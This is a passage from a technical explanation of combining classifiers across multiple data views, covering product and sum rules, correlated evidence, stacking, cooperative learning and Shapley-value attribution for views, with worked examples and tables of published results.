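Here $x_m$ is the reading from view $m$, and the left-hand side is the log of the odds that the case is positive. The first term on the right is the log of the prior odds, the odds before anyone looks at the views. Each term in the sum is the log of a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the reading $x_m$ is among positive cases than among negative ones.

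The equation is exact if the views are independent within each class, meaning that among the positive cases alone, or the negative cases alone, one view's reading does not help to predict the other's. The two views may still correlate over all cases, because both correlate with the label.

Kittler and colleagues derived the product rule from the same assumption. The probability of class $k$ is then proportional to

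$$P(k)^{-(M-1)}\prod_m P(k\mid x_m).$$

The first factor corrects for the base rate $P(k)$, which the product would otherwise count $M$ times because each of the $M$ views' probabilities includes it.

They derived a sum rule by adding a second assumption, that no view moves the probability far from the base rate. If $P(k\mid x_m)=P(k)(1+\delta_m)$ with every $\delta_m$ small, the product of the terms $(1+\delta_m)$ is close to $1+\sum_m\delta_m$. With equal base rates, this amounts to averaging the probabilities. Averaging needs the most restrictive assumptions in this derivation, although it looks like the choice that assumes least.

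The sum rule nevertheless did best. At the threshold described above, the error was 12.2% for the frontal photograph, 8.5% for the profile and 1.4% for the voice. The sum rule had an error of 0.7% and the product rule 1.4%. Taking the highest of the three scores gave 12.2%, the same as the frontal photograph alone. The test had only 37 genuine attempts and 1,332 by impostors, so the gap between 0.7% and 1.4% is about nine impostor attempts.

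On handwritten digits, the product rule did worse than any of the four classifiers alone. Because the rule multiplies the classifiers' probabilities, one near-zero score can rule out a class even if the other classifiers favor it. One of the four gave every class a probability of zero when a digit's strokes matched none of its stored patterns. Kittler and colleagues also showed mathematically that errors in the classifiers' probabilities damage a product more than a sum. The sum rule relies on a cruder approximation, but its lower sensitivity to these errors outweighed that disadvantage.

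Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that the arithmetic and geometric means give the same decisions when there are two classes and two classifiers. For a threshold of 50%, $p_1p_2>(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ simplifies to $p_1+p_2>1$. The equivalence fails with three classifiers. For example, scores of 0.99, 0.2 and 0.2 average 0.46, which is below the threshold, but multiplying their odds gives 99 × ¼ × ¼, or about 6 to 1 in favour.

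### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 100, and each of two views shows a reading ten times as common among positive cases as among negative ones. If the views are independent within each class, the odds rise to 100 to 100, a probability of 50%. If the second view only repeats the first, the odds rise to just 10 to 100, a probability of about 9%. Adding the two log-likelihood ratios gives 50% in both cases, which is too high when the second view repeats the first.

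Most real pairs of views fall in between. If both scores follow normal distributions, with equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$ within each class, two readings that each multiply the odds by $L$ should together multiply them by $L^{2/(1+\rho)}$.

| Correlation within each class | Correct multiplier | Correct probability | Probability from adding the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
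| 0.5 | 21.5 | 18% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 11.3 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 50% |

Averaging has the opposite fault. Each view alone gives a probability of 9%, so the average is also 9%, which is right if the second view repeats the first but far too low if the two are independent. Every fixed rule therefore assumes a certain amount of overlap between the views.

The harm from a wrong guess about how much the views overlap depends on how an operator uses the score. If all the views overlap equally, double counting inflates the probabilities but does not change the ranking of cases, and a threshold set on fresh data will correct for the error. If two views overlap and a third does not, the pair gets too much weight and the ranking becomes less accurate.

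### What averaging correlated scores gains

Averaging is supposed to cancel noise, and correlation limits how much it can cancel. Let $M$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let every pair have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Bigr).$$

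Averaging two independent scores with equal variance halves the variance. Averaging two scores with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 95% of it, and averaging a hundred scores with that pairwise correlation still leaves 90.1%, because averaging does not remove the variation they share.

The scores A, B and C from the first section show the effect on predictions. A and B each correlate 0.6 with the target Y and 0.9 with each other, while C correlates 0.4 with Y and is independent of A and B.

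| Scores in the average | Correlation with Y |
|---|---|
| A | 0.600 |
| A, B | 0.616 |
| A, C | 0.707 |
| A, B, C | 0.730 |
| A, C and two copies of B | 0.710 |
| A, C and four copies of B | 0.677 |

Although C is a weaker predictor than B, adding C to A helps far more than adding B does. Adding B to the average of A and C still helps a little, mainly because an equal split between A and C gives A too little weight. Further copies of B leave C with too little weight, and with four copies the result is worse than the average of A and C alone.

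### Learning the weights

An engineer with labelled data can fit the weights instead of guessing. For A, B and C the weights that minimise squared error satisfy

$$w_A+0.9\,w_B=0.6,\qquad 0.9\,w_A+w_B=0.6,\qquad w_C=0.4,$$

so A and B each get $0.6/1.9=0.316$ and C gets 0.4. If the engineer drops B and fits again, A's weight rises to 0.6. Nothing about A has changed, and the fit hardly has either, since the combination explains 53.9% of Y's variance with B and 52.0% without it. The weight of 0.316 describes A in B's company.

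Houthuys uses a formula that accounts for overlap in the same way. If $E$ is the matrix of covariances between the views' errors, the weights are proportional to the row sums of $E^{-1}$, scaled to add up to 1. The formula gives A and B 0.31 each and C 0.38. Without B, it gives A 0.6 and C 0.4. Two views that make the same mistakes therefore get about the same total weight as one of them would get without the other.

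Fitted weights are unstable when views are near-copies. In a sample where A happens to correlate 0.62 with Y and B 0.58, ordinary least squares gives A a weight of 0.52 and B only 0.12. Late fusion thus has the same instability as the sparse kernel mixtures, even without a penalty that favours short lists.

### Stacking

Fitting the weights to the classifiers' scores on their own training cases can also produce misleading weights. A flexible classifier can nearly memorise those cases, so its scores on them look excellent even if its view is useless. A second model trained on such scores would favour whichever view allowed the most memorising. Stacking avoids this by using out-of-fold scores, which come from classifiers that were not trained on the case in question.

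In van Loon and colleagues' version for several views, the programmer divides the training cases into, say, ten groups. For each view, a classifier learns from nine groups and scores the tenth, repeating until every case has a score. The scores form a table with one row per case and one column per view, and the second model learns to predict the label from that table. The finished system's classifiers, one per view, are then trained on all the training cases.

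LP-β, the method of Gehler and Nowozin that kept only three of seven flower features, is a form of stacking. It trains a support vector machine on each feature and collects out-of-fold scores by five-fold cross-validation. It then chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1, so that the right class's combined score beats the best wrong class's by as wide a margin as possible, with a penalty for cases that fall short. In multiple kernel learning all the features share one set of $\alpha$ values, whereas in LP-β each has its own. Gehler and Nowozin point out that this doesn't enlarge the set of possible classifiers. It changes which of them the penalty favours, and it removes the need to normalise the kernels against each other.

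They also raise a concern about stacking in general. The weights are fitted using classifiers trained on 80% of the cases, but the final system applies them to classifiers trained on every case. They judged the two sets of classifiers similar enough and saw no overfitting with one weight per view. Using a separate weight for each combination of view and class tended to do worse, since there were many more weights to fit.

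### Choosing views with the second model

If the second model can set weights to zero, stacking also selects views, which saves money when each view is a scan or a laboratory test. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (van Loon, Fokkema and colleagues, 2018) describes a side effect of using out-of-fold scores for this. A classifier with a useless view often does best by ignoring its features and predicting the average label of its training cases. With ten cases, five of them positive, and one held out at a time, a positive case scores 4/9 because four of the other nine are positive, while a negative case scores 5/9. The useless view's scores therefore separate the classes perfectly, but with the negative cases scoring higher.

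If the second model can use negative weights, it will fit this artefact. In the example, it gives the useless view a weight of −9 and an informative view a weight of zero. The artefact is weaker with fewer groups but does not disappear. Forbidding negative weights prevents the error, because the best weight for the useless view is then zero.

The 2018 paper tested the constraint on simulated data with 30 views, 10 of which held signal. Stacking with non-negative weights picked fewer useless views than the group lasso, a relative of the $p=1$ kernel mixture, in every setting, but it missed more of the views with signal in small samples. With thousands of cases, stacking often separated the views with signal from the useless ones perfectly, while the group lasso tended to pick more useless views as the sample grew. The two methods predicted about equally well when the sample was large and the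 views were uncorrelated, and the group lasso predicted slightly better otherwise.

Van Loon and colleagues (2020) compared seven second models, all with non-negative weights. The lasso penalises the sum of the weights and tends to keep one view from a correlated set. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares and spreads the weight across the set, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties. One test was to distinguish 85 people with inflammatory bowel disease from 42 healthy people using 356 sets of genes, each treated as a view. The stability measure is 1 if a method picks the same views every time and about 0 if it picks at random.

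| Second model | Accuracy | Average number of views kept | Stability of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 96.3% | 10.7 | 0.54 |
| Elastic net | 95.6% | 40.0 | 0.61 |
| Ridge regression | 94.8% | 132.7 | 0.64 |
| Weighted mean | 94.0% | 242.0 | 0.46 |
| Adding one view at a time | 92.8% | 2.6 | 0.20 |

The first three differ in accuracy by about two people out of 127, yet one kept 11 gene sets and another kept 133. So the list of selected views reflects the second model more than the disease. The selections also varied a good deal between training sets, although any two sets shared about nine tenths of their patients. On a harder problem, predicting whether breast cancer would return in 60 patients, the lasso's stability was only 0.33.

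van Loon and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. The lasso suits someone who wants to measure as few views as possible in future, and the elastic net suits someone who wants to know every view related to the outcome. These are the laboratory's question about cost and the doctor's question about association from the first section, and one selection cannot answer both.

### An agreement penalty between early and late fusion

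Instead of choosing a stage at which to fuse, Ding, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Learning for Multiview Analysis*, built a method with a dial between the stages. For two views $X$ and $Z$, it finds functions $f_X$ and $f_Z$ that minimise the average of

$$\tfrac12\bigl(y-f_X(X)-f_Z(Z)\bigr)^2+\tfrac a2\bigl(f_X(X)-f_Z(Z)\bigr)^2 .$$

The first term is the error of the summed prediction. The second penalises disagreement between the views, and $a$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $a=0$ and linear functions, the method is early fusion. With $a=1$, the best $f_X$ and $f_Z$ are each half the prediction of a model trained on that view alone, so their sum is the average of two separately trained models, which is a simple form of late fusion. The researchers choose $a$ by testing values on held-out data, and values above 1 sometimes do best.

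Whether the penalty helps depends on the overlap. For A and B, raising $a$ from 0 to 1 lowers both weights from 0.316 to 0.300 and increases the squared error only from 0.621 to 0.622. For A and C, the same change halves both weights and increases the error from 0.48 to 0.61, because independent views need not agree.

The benefit for A and B arises in small samples. In the sample with correlations of 0.62 and 0.58, setting $a=1$ changes the weights from 0.52 and 0.12 to 0.31 and 0.29, which predict new cases slightly better. These gains add up over thousands of features. In simulations with 200 cases, Ding and colleagues found the method most useful when the views were correlated and both contained signal. When the views were uncorrelated and only one contained signal, the basic method predicted less accurately than a model trained on that view alone, but a version with a separate penalty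 for each view matched that model.

The real data came from 53 pregnant women, with 1,322 proteins and 3,529 metabolites measured in blood, and the task was to predict the time until labour began. The results are averages over ten random splits into 40 training and 13 test patients.

| Method | Mean squared error on test patients |
|---|---|
| Proteins only | 475.5 |
| Metabolites only | 381.1 |
| Early fusion | 406.4 |
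| Late fusion with fitted weights | 493.3 |
| Cooperative learning | 335.8 |

Early and late fusion both did worse than the better view alone. The test sets were tiny, but cooperative learning beat early fusion by 70.5 on average, about twice the standard deviation of that lead across the splits. The chosen value of $a$ averaged 0.9, close to the setting that averages two separate models. This suggests that late fusion did poorly because its combination weights were fit on 40 patients, not because the views were trained separately.

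### Discounting repeated evidence

The remaining approach keeps separate classifiers and tries to detect the overlap case by case. It builds on evidential fusion, in which each view's network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. With $K$ classes and evidence $e_k$, the belief in class $k$ is $e_k/S$ and the uncertainty is $K/S$, where $S=\sum_k(e_k+1)$, so the beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. These outputs are often merged with the Dempster–Shafer rule, which treats the views as independent. If a view assigns a belief of 0.8 to "safe" and leaves 0.2 uncertain, merging it with an exact copy of itself raises the belief to 0.96 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.04.

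The rule is currently used on views that plainly overlap. *Trusted Multi-View Deep Learning Classification of Fetal Congenital Heart Disease* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to five ultrasound views of a fetus's heart and a sixth computed from them. Accuracy was 95% with the sixth view and 91% without it. Uncertainty rose for poor images, but that doesn't test whether predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

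In *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) proposed CAFE, which trains one network on each view and another on all the views joined. For each case, it measures the difference between the evidence from each pair of views, then multiplies the beliefs passed between the two by that pair's share of the total difference. This weakens similar evidence, and the lost part becomes uncertainty. Another network then assigns each of these networks a weight for the case, and a penalty during training discourages large weights on two networks with similar evidence.

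They tested the idea on 1,500 artificial cases in three classes. View A identifies class 1, view C identifies class 2, and view B is nearly a copy of A. They started with A and C, added B once and then twice, and compared CAFE with a plain average of the views' outputs. The table gives the plain average's changes in percentage points.

| | Accuracy, one B | Accuracy, two Bs | Confidence, one B | Confidence, two Bs |
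|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −0.84 | −0.42 | +4.21 | +5.62 |
| Class 2 | −1.94 | −4.26 | −6.96 | −11.24 |

Confidence in class 1 rose but accuracy did not, which is double counting. Class 2 depends on C, which the copies outweighed, so its accuracy and confidence both fell. CAFE kept all the changes within about 1.2 points.

The researchers then copied one view up to four times in four real data sets. Two earlier methods lost 33.0 and 35.7 points of accuracy, and two others lost 7.5 and 9.7. CAFE lost only 3.4, though an ideal method would lose nothing because the copies add no information.

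On six standard data sets without added copies, CAFE averaged 90.2% accuracy, against 87.8% for the best competitor. Most of that lead comes from one collection of scene photographs, where it led by 7.4 points. On three of the six, its lead was 0.2 points or less. The researchers set the strength of its penalties separately for each data set.

Its average calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 7.0%, against 18.9% for the best competitor. Double counting explains only part of that difference. On a set of leaves from 100 species, an earlier method that uses the Dempster–Shafer rule was right 87.6% of the time but had a calibration error of 81.5%, so its confidence must have been far too low. The likely cause is the formula $K/S$, which makes uncertainty high when there are many classes.

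CAFE's discount also has two limitations. It compares the evidence on one case at a time, so it cannot distinguish two independent views that agree from a view and its copy. Yet agreement between independent views should raise confidence, as in the example where the probability rose to 50%. With only two views, the formula discounts nothing, however much they overlap, because the single pair accounts for all the differences.

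## Shapley values for whole views

The weight on a view depends on which other views the classifier has. In the late-fusion example, A's fitted weight was 0.316 with B and 0.6 without it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for cooperative games, averages a view's effect over every possible set of the other views.

### Coalitions, payoffs and orders

Each view is a player, and a coalition $S$ is a subset of the views. The payoff $v(S)$ is the quantity to divide, measured with only the views in $S$ available. For the scores A, B and C, let the payoff be the share of Y's variance that a weighted sum of the coalition's scores can explain, with the weights refitted for each coalition.

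| Coalition | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.36 |
| B | 0.36 |
| C | 0.16 |
| A, B | 0.379 |
| A, C | 0.52 |
| B, C | 0.52 |
| A, B, C | 0.539 |

C adds 0.16 to any coalition it joins, because it is independent of A and B. A adds 0.36 if B is absent and only 0.019 if B is present. A view's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the views can join. A comes before B in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 0.189. B's is also 0.189, and C's is 0.16.

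For $M$ views, with $N$ the set of all of them, the share of view $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what view $j$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front of it is the proportion of orders in which exactly the views in $S$ come before $j$. With three views, this fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ has one view and 1/3 when it has two.

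### What the axioms settle

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the payoff of all the views together minus the payoff of no views. Symmetry, also called anonymity, means that two views get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition. Under the dummy axiom, a view that always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount, so a view that never adds anything gets zero. Linearity means that if the payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each view's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

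Three of the axioms are enough to find the Shapley values of A, B and C without the formula. The dummy axiom gives C 0.16. Efficiency requires A and B to divide the remaining 0.379, and symmetry requires them to divide it equally. Linearity means that if the payoff is an average over a dataset, a view's share is the average of its shares in the individual cases.

The uniqueness proof starts from a table of payoffs like the one above, and building that table requires three choices: what counts as a player, what the payoff measures, and what it means for a view to be missing. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) accordingly treats the Shapley value as one way of summarising a model's behaviour, chosen separately from which behaviour to summarise and how to remove a view. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found that researchers had set up the game in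 so many ways, with such different results, that the proof no longer gave a reason to prefer any one set of shares.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

The payoff can be the model's output for a single case. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, trained a model to estimate the probability that a driver will make an insurance claim, and grouped its 23 features into three views: personal information, track record and car details. The average estimate was 27.3%. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three earlier claims, the track record raised the estimate, the car raised it a little, and the personal information lowered it. The three views' Shapley values add up to the difference between his estimate and the average.

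Even for one prediction, the views' shares depend on the scale used for the model's output. Suppose that a model's log-odds start at −3, one view adds 2.5 and another adds 1. The total is 0.5, so the model predicts "positive". The two views' shares are 71% and 29% in log-odds, 72% and 28% in probability, and 50% each if the payoff is the decision itself, because neither view reaches the threshold alone. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that in simple models of this kind the choice among these three payoffs can change the sign of a feature's share and which feature ranks as most important.

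To divide the credit for good predictions, the payoff has to involve the labels, because a payoff based only on outputs doesn't measure whether they are right. *Lluna* and *SHAPE*, two methods for models with several kinds of input, both use labels in their payoffs. *Lluna* (2026) mostly uses the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On one of its tasks, a view added 0.128 to the payoff on average, but its share was positive in only 67.5% of test cases.

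Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, argue that averages over a dataset hide differences between individual clips. In their data, a motorcycle is hard to see in one clip and easy to see in another, so sound and picture can contribute differently to the same label. They compute shares for each clip, with a payoff equal to the number of views in the coalition if the prediction is right and zero if it is wrong. With two views, if the sound alone is enough and the picture alone is not, their shares are 1.5 and 0.5. But the shares are 1 and 1 both when either view is enough and when the model needs both. The measure can therefore show that one view dominates, but it cannot distinguish redundant views from complementary ones.

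*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) uses accuracy over a whole dataset as the payoff. It keeps the trained model fixed and replaces a missing view with zeros. For the empty coalition, it uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. It divides each view's share by the model's accuracy. It also reports a cooperation score on the same scale, calculated as the accuracy with both views, minus the accuracy with each alone, plus the accuracy with neither.

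| Task and fusion method | Accuracy | Share of each view | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets, early fusion | 95.0% | Image 0.5, text 64.4 | 1.0 |
| Sentiment of videos, early fusion | 80.2% | Audio 0.0, transcript 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Logic of sentence pairs, early fusion | 82.5% | Premise 21.3, hypothesis 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic of sentence pairs, late fusion | 69.8% | Premise 6.4, hypothesis 45.8 | 10.6 |

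In the last task, the model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model must compare the two sentences, which explains the high cooperation score with early fusion. Cooperation and accuracy are both lower with late fusion.

The shares are not comparable across tasks. Text gets 64.4 for the tweets and 11.5 for the videos, but a classifier that calls every video positive is already right 71% of the time, so the shares for the videos add up to only the model's accuracy above 71%.

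### Retraining or masking

There are two broad ways to obtain the payoff of a coalition. One is to train a new model on that coalition's views alone, as in the A, B and C example. The other is to keep the full model and mask the missing views, which means replacing their values with something uninformative. The published figures for the sentence pairs allow a direct comparison, because Hu and colleagues also trained a separate model on each sentence. With early fusion as the full model, the two methods give these results:

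| | Premise only | Hypothesis only | Both | Premise's share | Hypothesis's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros in a fixed model | 33.4% | 47.3% | 82.5% | 17.6 points | 31.5 points |
| A new model for each coalition | 33.8% | 66.3% | 82.5% | 8.3 points | 40.8 points |

The shares add up to 49.1 points in both rows, which is the model's margin over chance, but retraining halves the premise's share. A model trained on the hypothesis alone learns to use clues in its wording and is right two thirds of the time. The fused model learned to use the hypothesis together with a premise and does much worse when the premise is blank. Part of that loss may come from the blank itself, which did not appear in training.

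Masking therefore measures how much a model relies on a view, while retraining measures how much performance is lost without it. The shares in *Lluna* come from a fixed model, so they describe reliance. Retraining results apply to a learning method, not to one trained model, as Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*. In their simulation with two nearly identical groups of features, scrambling one group in a fixed model raised the squared error by 2.64, while retraining without it made practically no difference.

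Masking a view also requires choosing what to put in its place. Options include zeros, interventional removal and conditional removal. A related problem arises when a view is already missing from the data, for example because a patient never had a scan. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) uses the term "phantom attribution" for credit assigned to a view with no observed data for that patient.

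### A view as one player

Shapley values are usually hard to compute because the number of coalitions doubles with every added player. Fifty features have about $10^{15}$ coalitions. Grouping the same features into five views, each treated as one player, leaves 32 coalitions, including the empty one. An engineer can compute the exact shares by running a masked model 32 times per case, or by training 31 models. Ten views need 1,024 coalitions, which is still feasible for small models. The 69 kernels in the protein experiment of Kloft and colleagues would need about $6\times10^{20}$, so anyone with that many views has to estimate the shares from a random sample of orderings of the views.

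Many researchers instead compute a Shapley value for each feature and add up the values within each view, which can give a different answer. Suppose that three features are exact copies of one another and that any of them alone explains 0.36 of the variance. One view contains two of the copies and another view contains the third. With the features as players, each feature gets 0.12, so the views get 0.24 and 0.12. With the views as players, each view gets 0.18, which is more sensible because they hold the same information. Treating views as players keeps duplicate features within a view from increasing its share, but the shares still depend on how the features are divided into views.

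Jullum and colleagues proved that the two methods agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per view, and the views are independent. Late fusion by adding scores meets the first condition, but views are rarely independent.

Au and colleagues worked out where the difference comes from. They split a payoff into the effect of each feature alone, the extra effect of each pair, of each trio, and so on. The Shapley value divides each effect equally among the players in it. For a pair with one feature in each of two views, both methods give each view half. For a trio with two features in one view and one in another, adding up the features' Shapley values gives the views two thirds and one third, while treating each view as a single player gives them half each. The methods can therefore differ only through effects that involve at least three features and more than one view. The overlap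 among the three copies is an effect of this kind.

Jullum and colleagues measured the difference in simulations. They drew ten features with correlations between 0 and 0.9, grouped them into three or five views, and computed both kinds of share for 100 cases. For linear models, and for a curved model with no interactions across views, the gap grew with the correlation. It was generally larger with three views than with five. Correlation within a view mattered little, since the gap stayed small when they fixed it at 0.87 and kept the correlation between views low. Adding products of features from different views to the linear model also made no visible difference to the gap.

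When the researchers added interactions across views to the curved model, they found a large gap even for independent features. This is odd because every interaction in that model involves only two features. With independent features, such a model creates no effects of three or more features, so by the argument of Au and colleagues the two methods should agree exactly. Sampling error may explain the gap, since the researchers estimated each payoff from 1,000 random draws and the interactions contain terms that vary widely. The growth of the gap with correlation does fit the theory, because correlation creates effects among many features even in a linear model.

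### Adding up absolute values

Another common measure adds up the absolute Shapley values of the features in each view. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) introduced it for models that take an image and a text, where the features are pieces of the text and patches of the image. It reports each view's sum as a percentage of the total.

They chose not to use accuracy because a model can rely heavily on the image and still give the wrong answer. Accuracy-based measures also fail when the task is to decide whether a caption matches an image. If the model correctly reports a mismatch, deleting the image will usually leave that answer unchanged, so the image seems to contribute nothing.

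Three well-known models of this type differed on a test with altered captions. The text's percentage averaged 41.9% for LXMERT, 50.7% for CLIP and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models rely more on images or on text, and these results suggest that the balance varies from model to model. The percentages hardly depended on performance. When the captions in a counting test changed from small numbers to larger ones, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, but the text's percentage only moved from 47.3% to 46.4%. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) has since extended the approach to speech recognition from sound and video.

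These percentages measure the total size of the effects of a view's features, ignoring their signs, which differs from the view's Shapley value. Suppose two image patches have shares of +0.4 and −0.4, and the text has a share of +0.2. If the signs are kept, the image's shares cancel and the text accounts for the whole change in the output. With absolute values, the image gets 80% of the credit, and the total no longer equals the change in the output, so the efficiency axiom fails. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports similar percentages for visualisation, but warns that they show magnitude and not support for the prediction, and keeps the signed values for analysis. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) objects that *MM-SHAP* discards the direction of each effect and the interactions between views, and that its results are sensitive to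 masking.

Summing absolute values also tends to favour views with many features, because small errors of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling. Parcalabescu and Frank reduced this problem by cutting the image into more patches when the text was longer. Other researchers divide the total by the number of features, which can change the ranking. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) describes a wrist device that detects hair pulling and skin picking. The distance sensors had the highest total, 12.72, followed by the motion sensors with 10.34 and the temperature sensors with 1.68. Per feature, two small sets of summary statistics for temperature and motion scored highest, although their totals were near the bottom of the list.

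Neither ranking shows how informative the sensors are. The motion and temperature sequences had the same number of features in the fused network, yet motion scored six times as high. Networks trained on motion alone or temperature alone distinguished the gestures almost equally well, with average F1 scores (which combine missed and false detections) of 0.484 and 0.470. Temperature may have added little to the fused network once it had the other sensors.

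### Uncertainty about a share

A share computed from limited data is an estimate, but most papers report it as a single number. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, add an uncertainty interval. They train a new model for each coalition and define its payoff as the reduction in prediction error from a baseline that uses no views. If the models are ideal, the average payoff under squared error is the variance explained, as in the A, B and C example. Under cross-entropy, it is the mutual information between the coalition's views and the label.

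The method has four steps:

1. Train a model for every coalition on one half of the data.
2. Compute each view's share for every case in the other half.
3. Fit curves that predict a high and a low percentile of those shares from a case's features.
4. For a new case, read the interval for each view off the two curves.

The new case needs an interval because its true share depends on its label, which is still unknown. The third step uses conformal inference, which sets the interval's width from held-out cases so that it contains the true value about as often as intended, without assuming a particular distribution. The intervals describe how a share varies from case to case for one set of trained models. They do not show how much the average share would change if the researchers retrained the models on different data, which someone comparing two views would usually want to know.

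Chandy and colleagues also use the intervals to choose views. For each case, they rank the views by the upper end of the interval and keep the highest few. In simulated data with ten views, a few of them predicted nearly as well as all ten. In a test on handwritten digits, they cut each image into nine patches and treated each as a view. The central patch had the highest average share, but for some images the method chose a different one.

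Their medical data came from 557 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease. The views were brain scans for two proteins, amyloid and tau, and a measure of the thickness of the brain's outer layer from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The task was to predict a score for memory and thinking. Accuracy improved quickly up to two views, then levelled off or fell slightly. The researchers also tested whether each view's typical share was above zero in different groups of people:

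| View | p-value, women | p-value, men |
|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Tau | 0.014 | 1.00 |
| MRI | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

They interpret the difference between women and men as consistent with evidence that the disease progresses differently in the two sexes. The p-values are weak support for that. The test is only for shares above zero, so a p-value of 1.00 means that the typical share was clearly negative and that adding the scan made predictions for men worse. This can easily happen when each model is trained on about 175 people. The test also treats 175 values from one fitted curve as independent observations, which can make the p-values far too extreme. The two columns are also among 36 tests across groups defined by sex, genes, diagnosis and education, and some small p-values would appear by chance in a set that size.

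## What stands in for a missing view

Computing Shapley values for a fused classifier without retraining it requires running the classifier on coalitions that lack some of its views. A classifier built for three views still expects three inputs, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. When views overlap, the choice of stand-in can determine which of them gets the credit.

### Two ways to fill the gap

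Suppose a classifier predicts a diagnosis from a scan and a blood test, and the coalition contains only the scan. With interventional removal, the engineer substitutes blood tests from many randomly chosen patients, one at a time, and averages the classifier's outputs. With conditional removal, the engineer chooses only from patients whose scans resemble the scan being classified.

In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x_S$ the readings of the views in the coalition $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing views, which vary from case to case. The two payoffs are

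$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The first average runs over all cases, and the second only over cases where the present views have the values $x_S$. Many papers call interventional removal "marginal" or "off-manifold" and conditional removal "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region where real data lie. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list a third common choice, a fixed reference value such as the zeros in *SHAPE*.

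Written as integrals over the possible values $u$ of the missing views, the payoffs differ in one factor:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\int f(x_S,u)\,p(u)\,du,\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\int f(x_S,u)\,p(u\mid x_S)\,du .$$

If the views are independent, the present views give no information about the missing ones, so $p(u\mid x_S)=p(u)$ and the payoffs are equal for every classifier. Zero correlation is not always enough. If A is symmetric around zero and B is the square of A, their correlation is zero, but A determines B exactly. If the views are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence.

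### A weighted sum of two correlated views

The difference is easy to calculate for a fused score $w_AA+w_BB$. Let A and B be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be $\rho$. The case to explain has readings $a$ and $b$. Someone who knows only that A reads $a$ should expect B to read $\rho a$ on average, which gives these payoffs:

| Views present | Interventional payoff | Conditional payoff |
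|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | $0$ |
| A | $w_Aa$ | $w_Aa+w_B\rho a$ |
| B | $w_Bb$ | $w_Bb+w_A\rho b$ |
| A and B | $w_Aa+w_Bb$ | $w_Aa+w_Bb$ |

A's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes after B. With interventional removal, both amounts are $w_Aa$, so that is A's share. With conditional removal, the share is

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\bigl(w_Aa+w_B\rho a\bigr)+\tfrac12\bigl(w_Aa-w_A\rho b\bigr)=w_Aa+\frac{\rho}{2}\bigl(w_Ba-w_Ab\bigr).$$

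*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the same formula. The correction adds to A half of B's contribution as predicted from A's reading, and subtracts half of A's own contribution as predicted from B's reading. B's correction is equal and opposite, so the total does not change. A third view C that is independent of both gets $w_Cc$ with either method.

The interventional result holds for any classifier that sums one term per view, including kernel mixtures and many late-fusion systems. For a given case, each view's share is its term minus that term's average, no matter how strongly the views are correlated.

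### One case and two fused scores

Of the three scores from the first section, A and B have a correlation of 0.9. In one case, $a=2$, $b=2$ and $c=1$. One engineer fuses the views as A + C and another as B + C. Both systems output 3 for this case, and their outputs have a correlation of 0.95 across all cases.

| Fused score | Removal | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + C | Interventional | 2 | 0 | 1 |
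| A + C | Conditional | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
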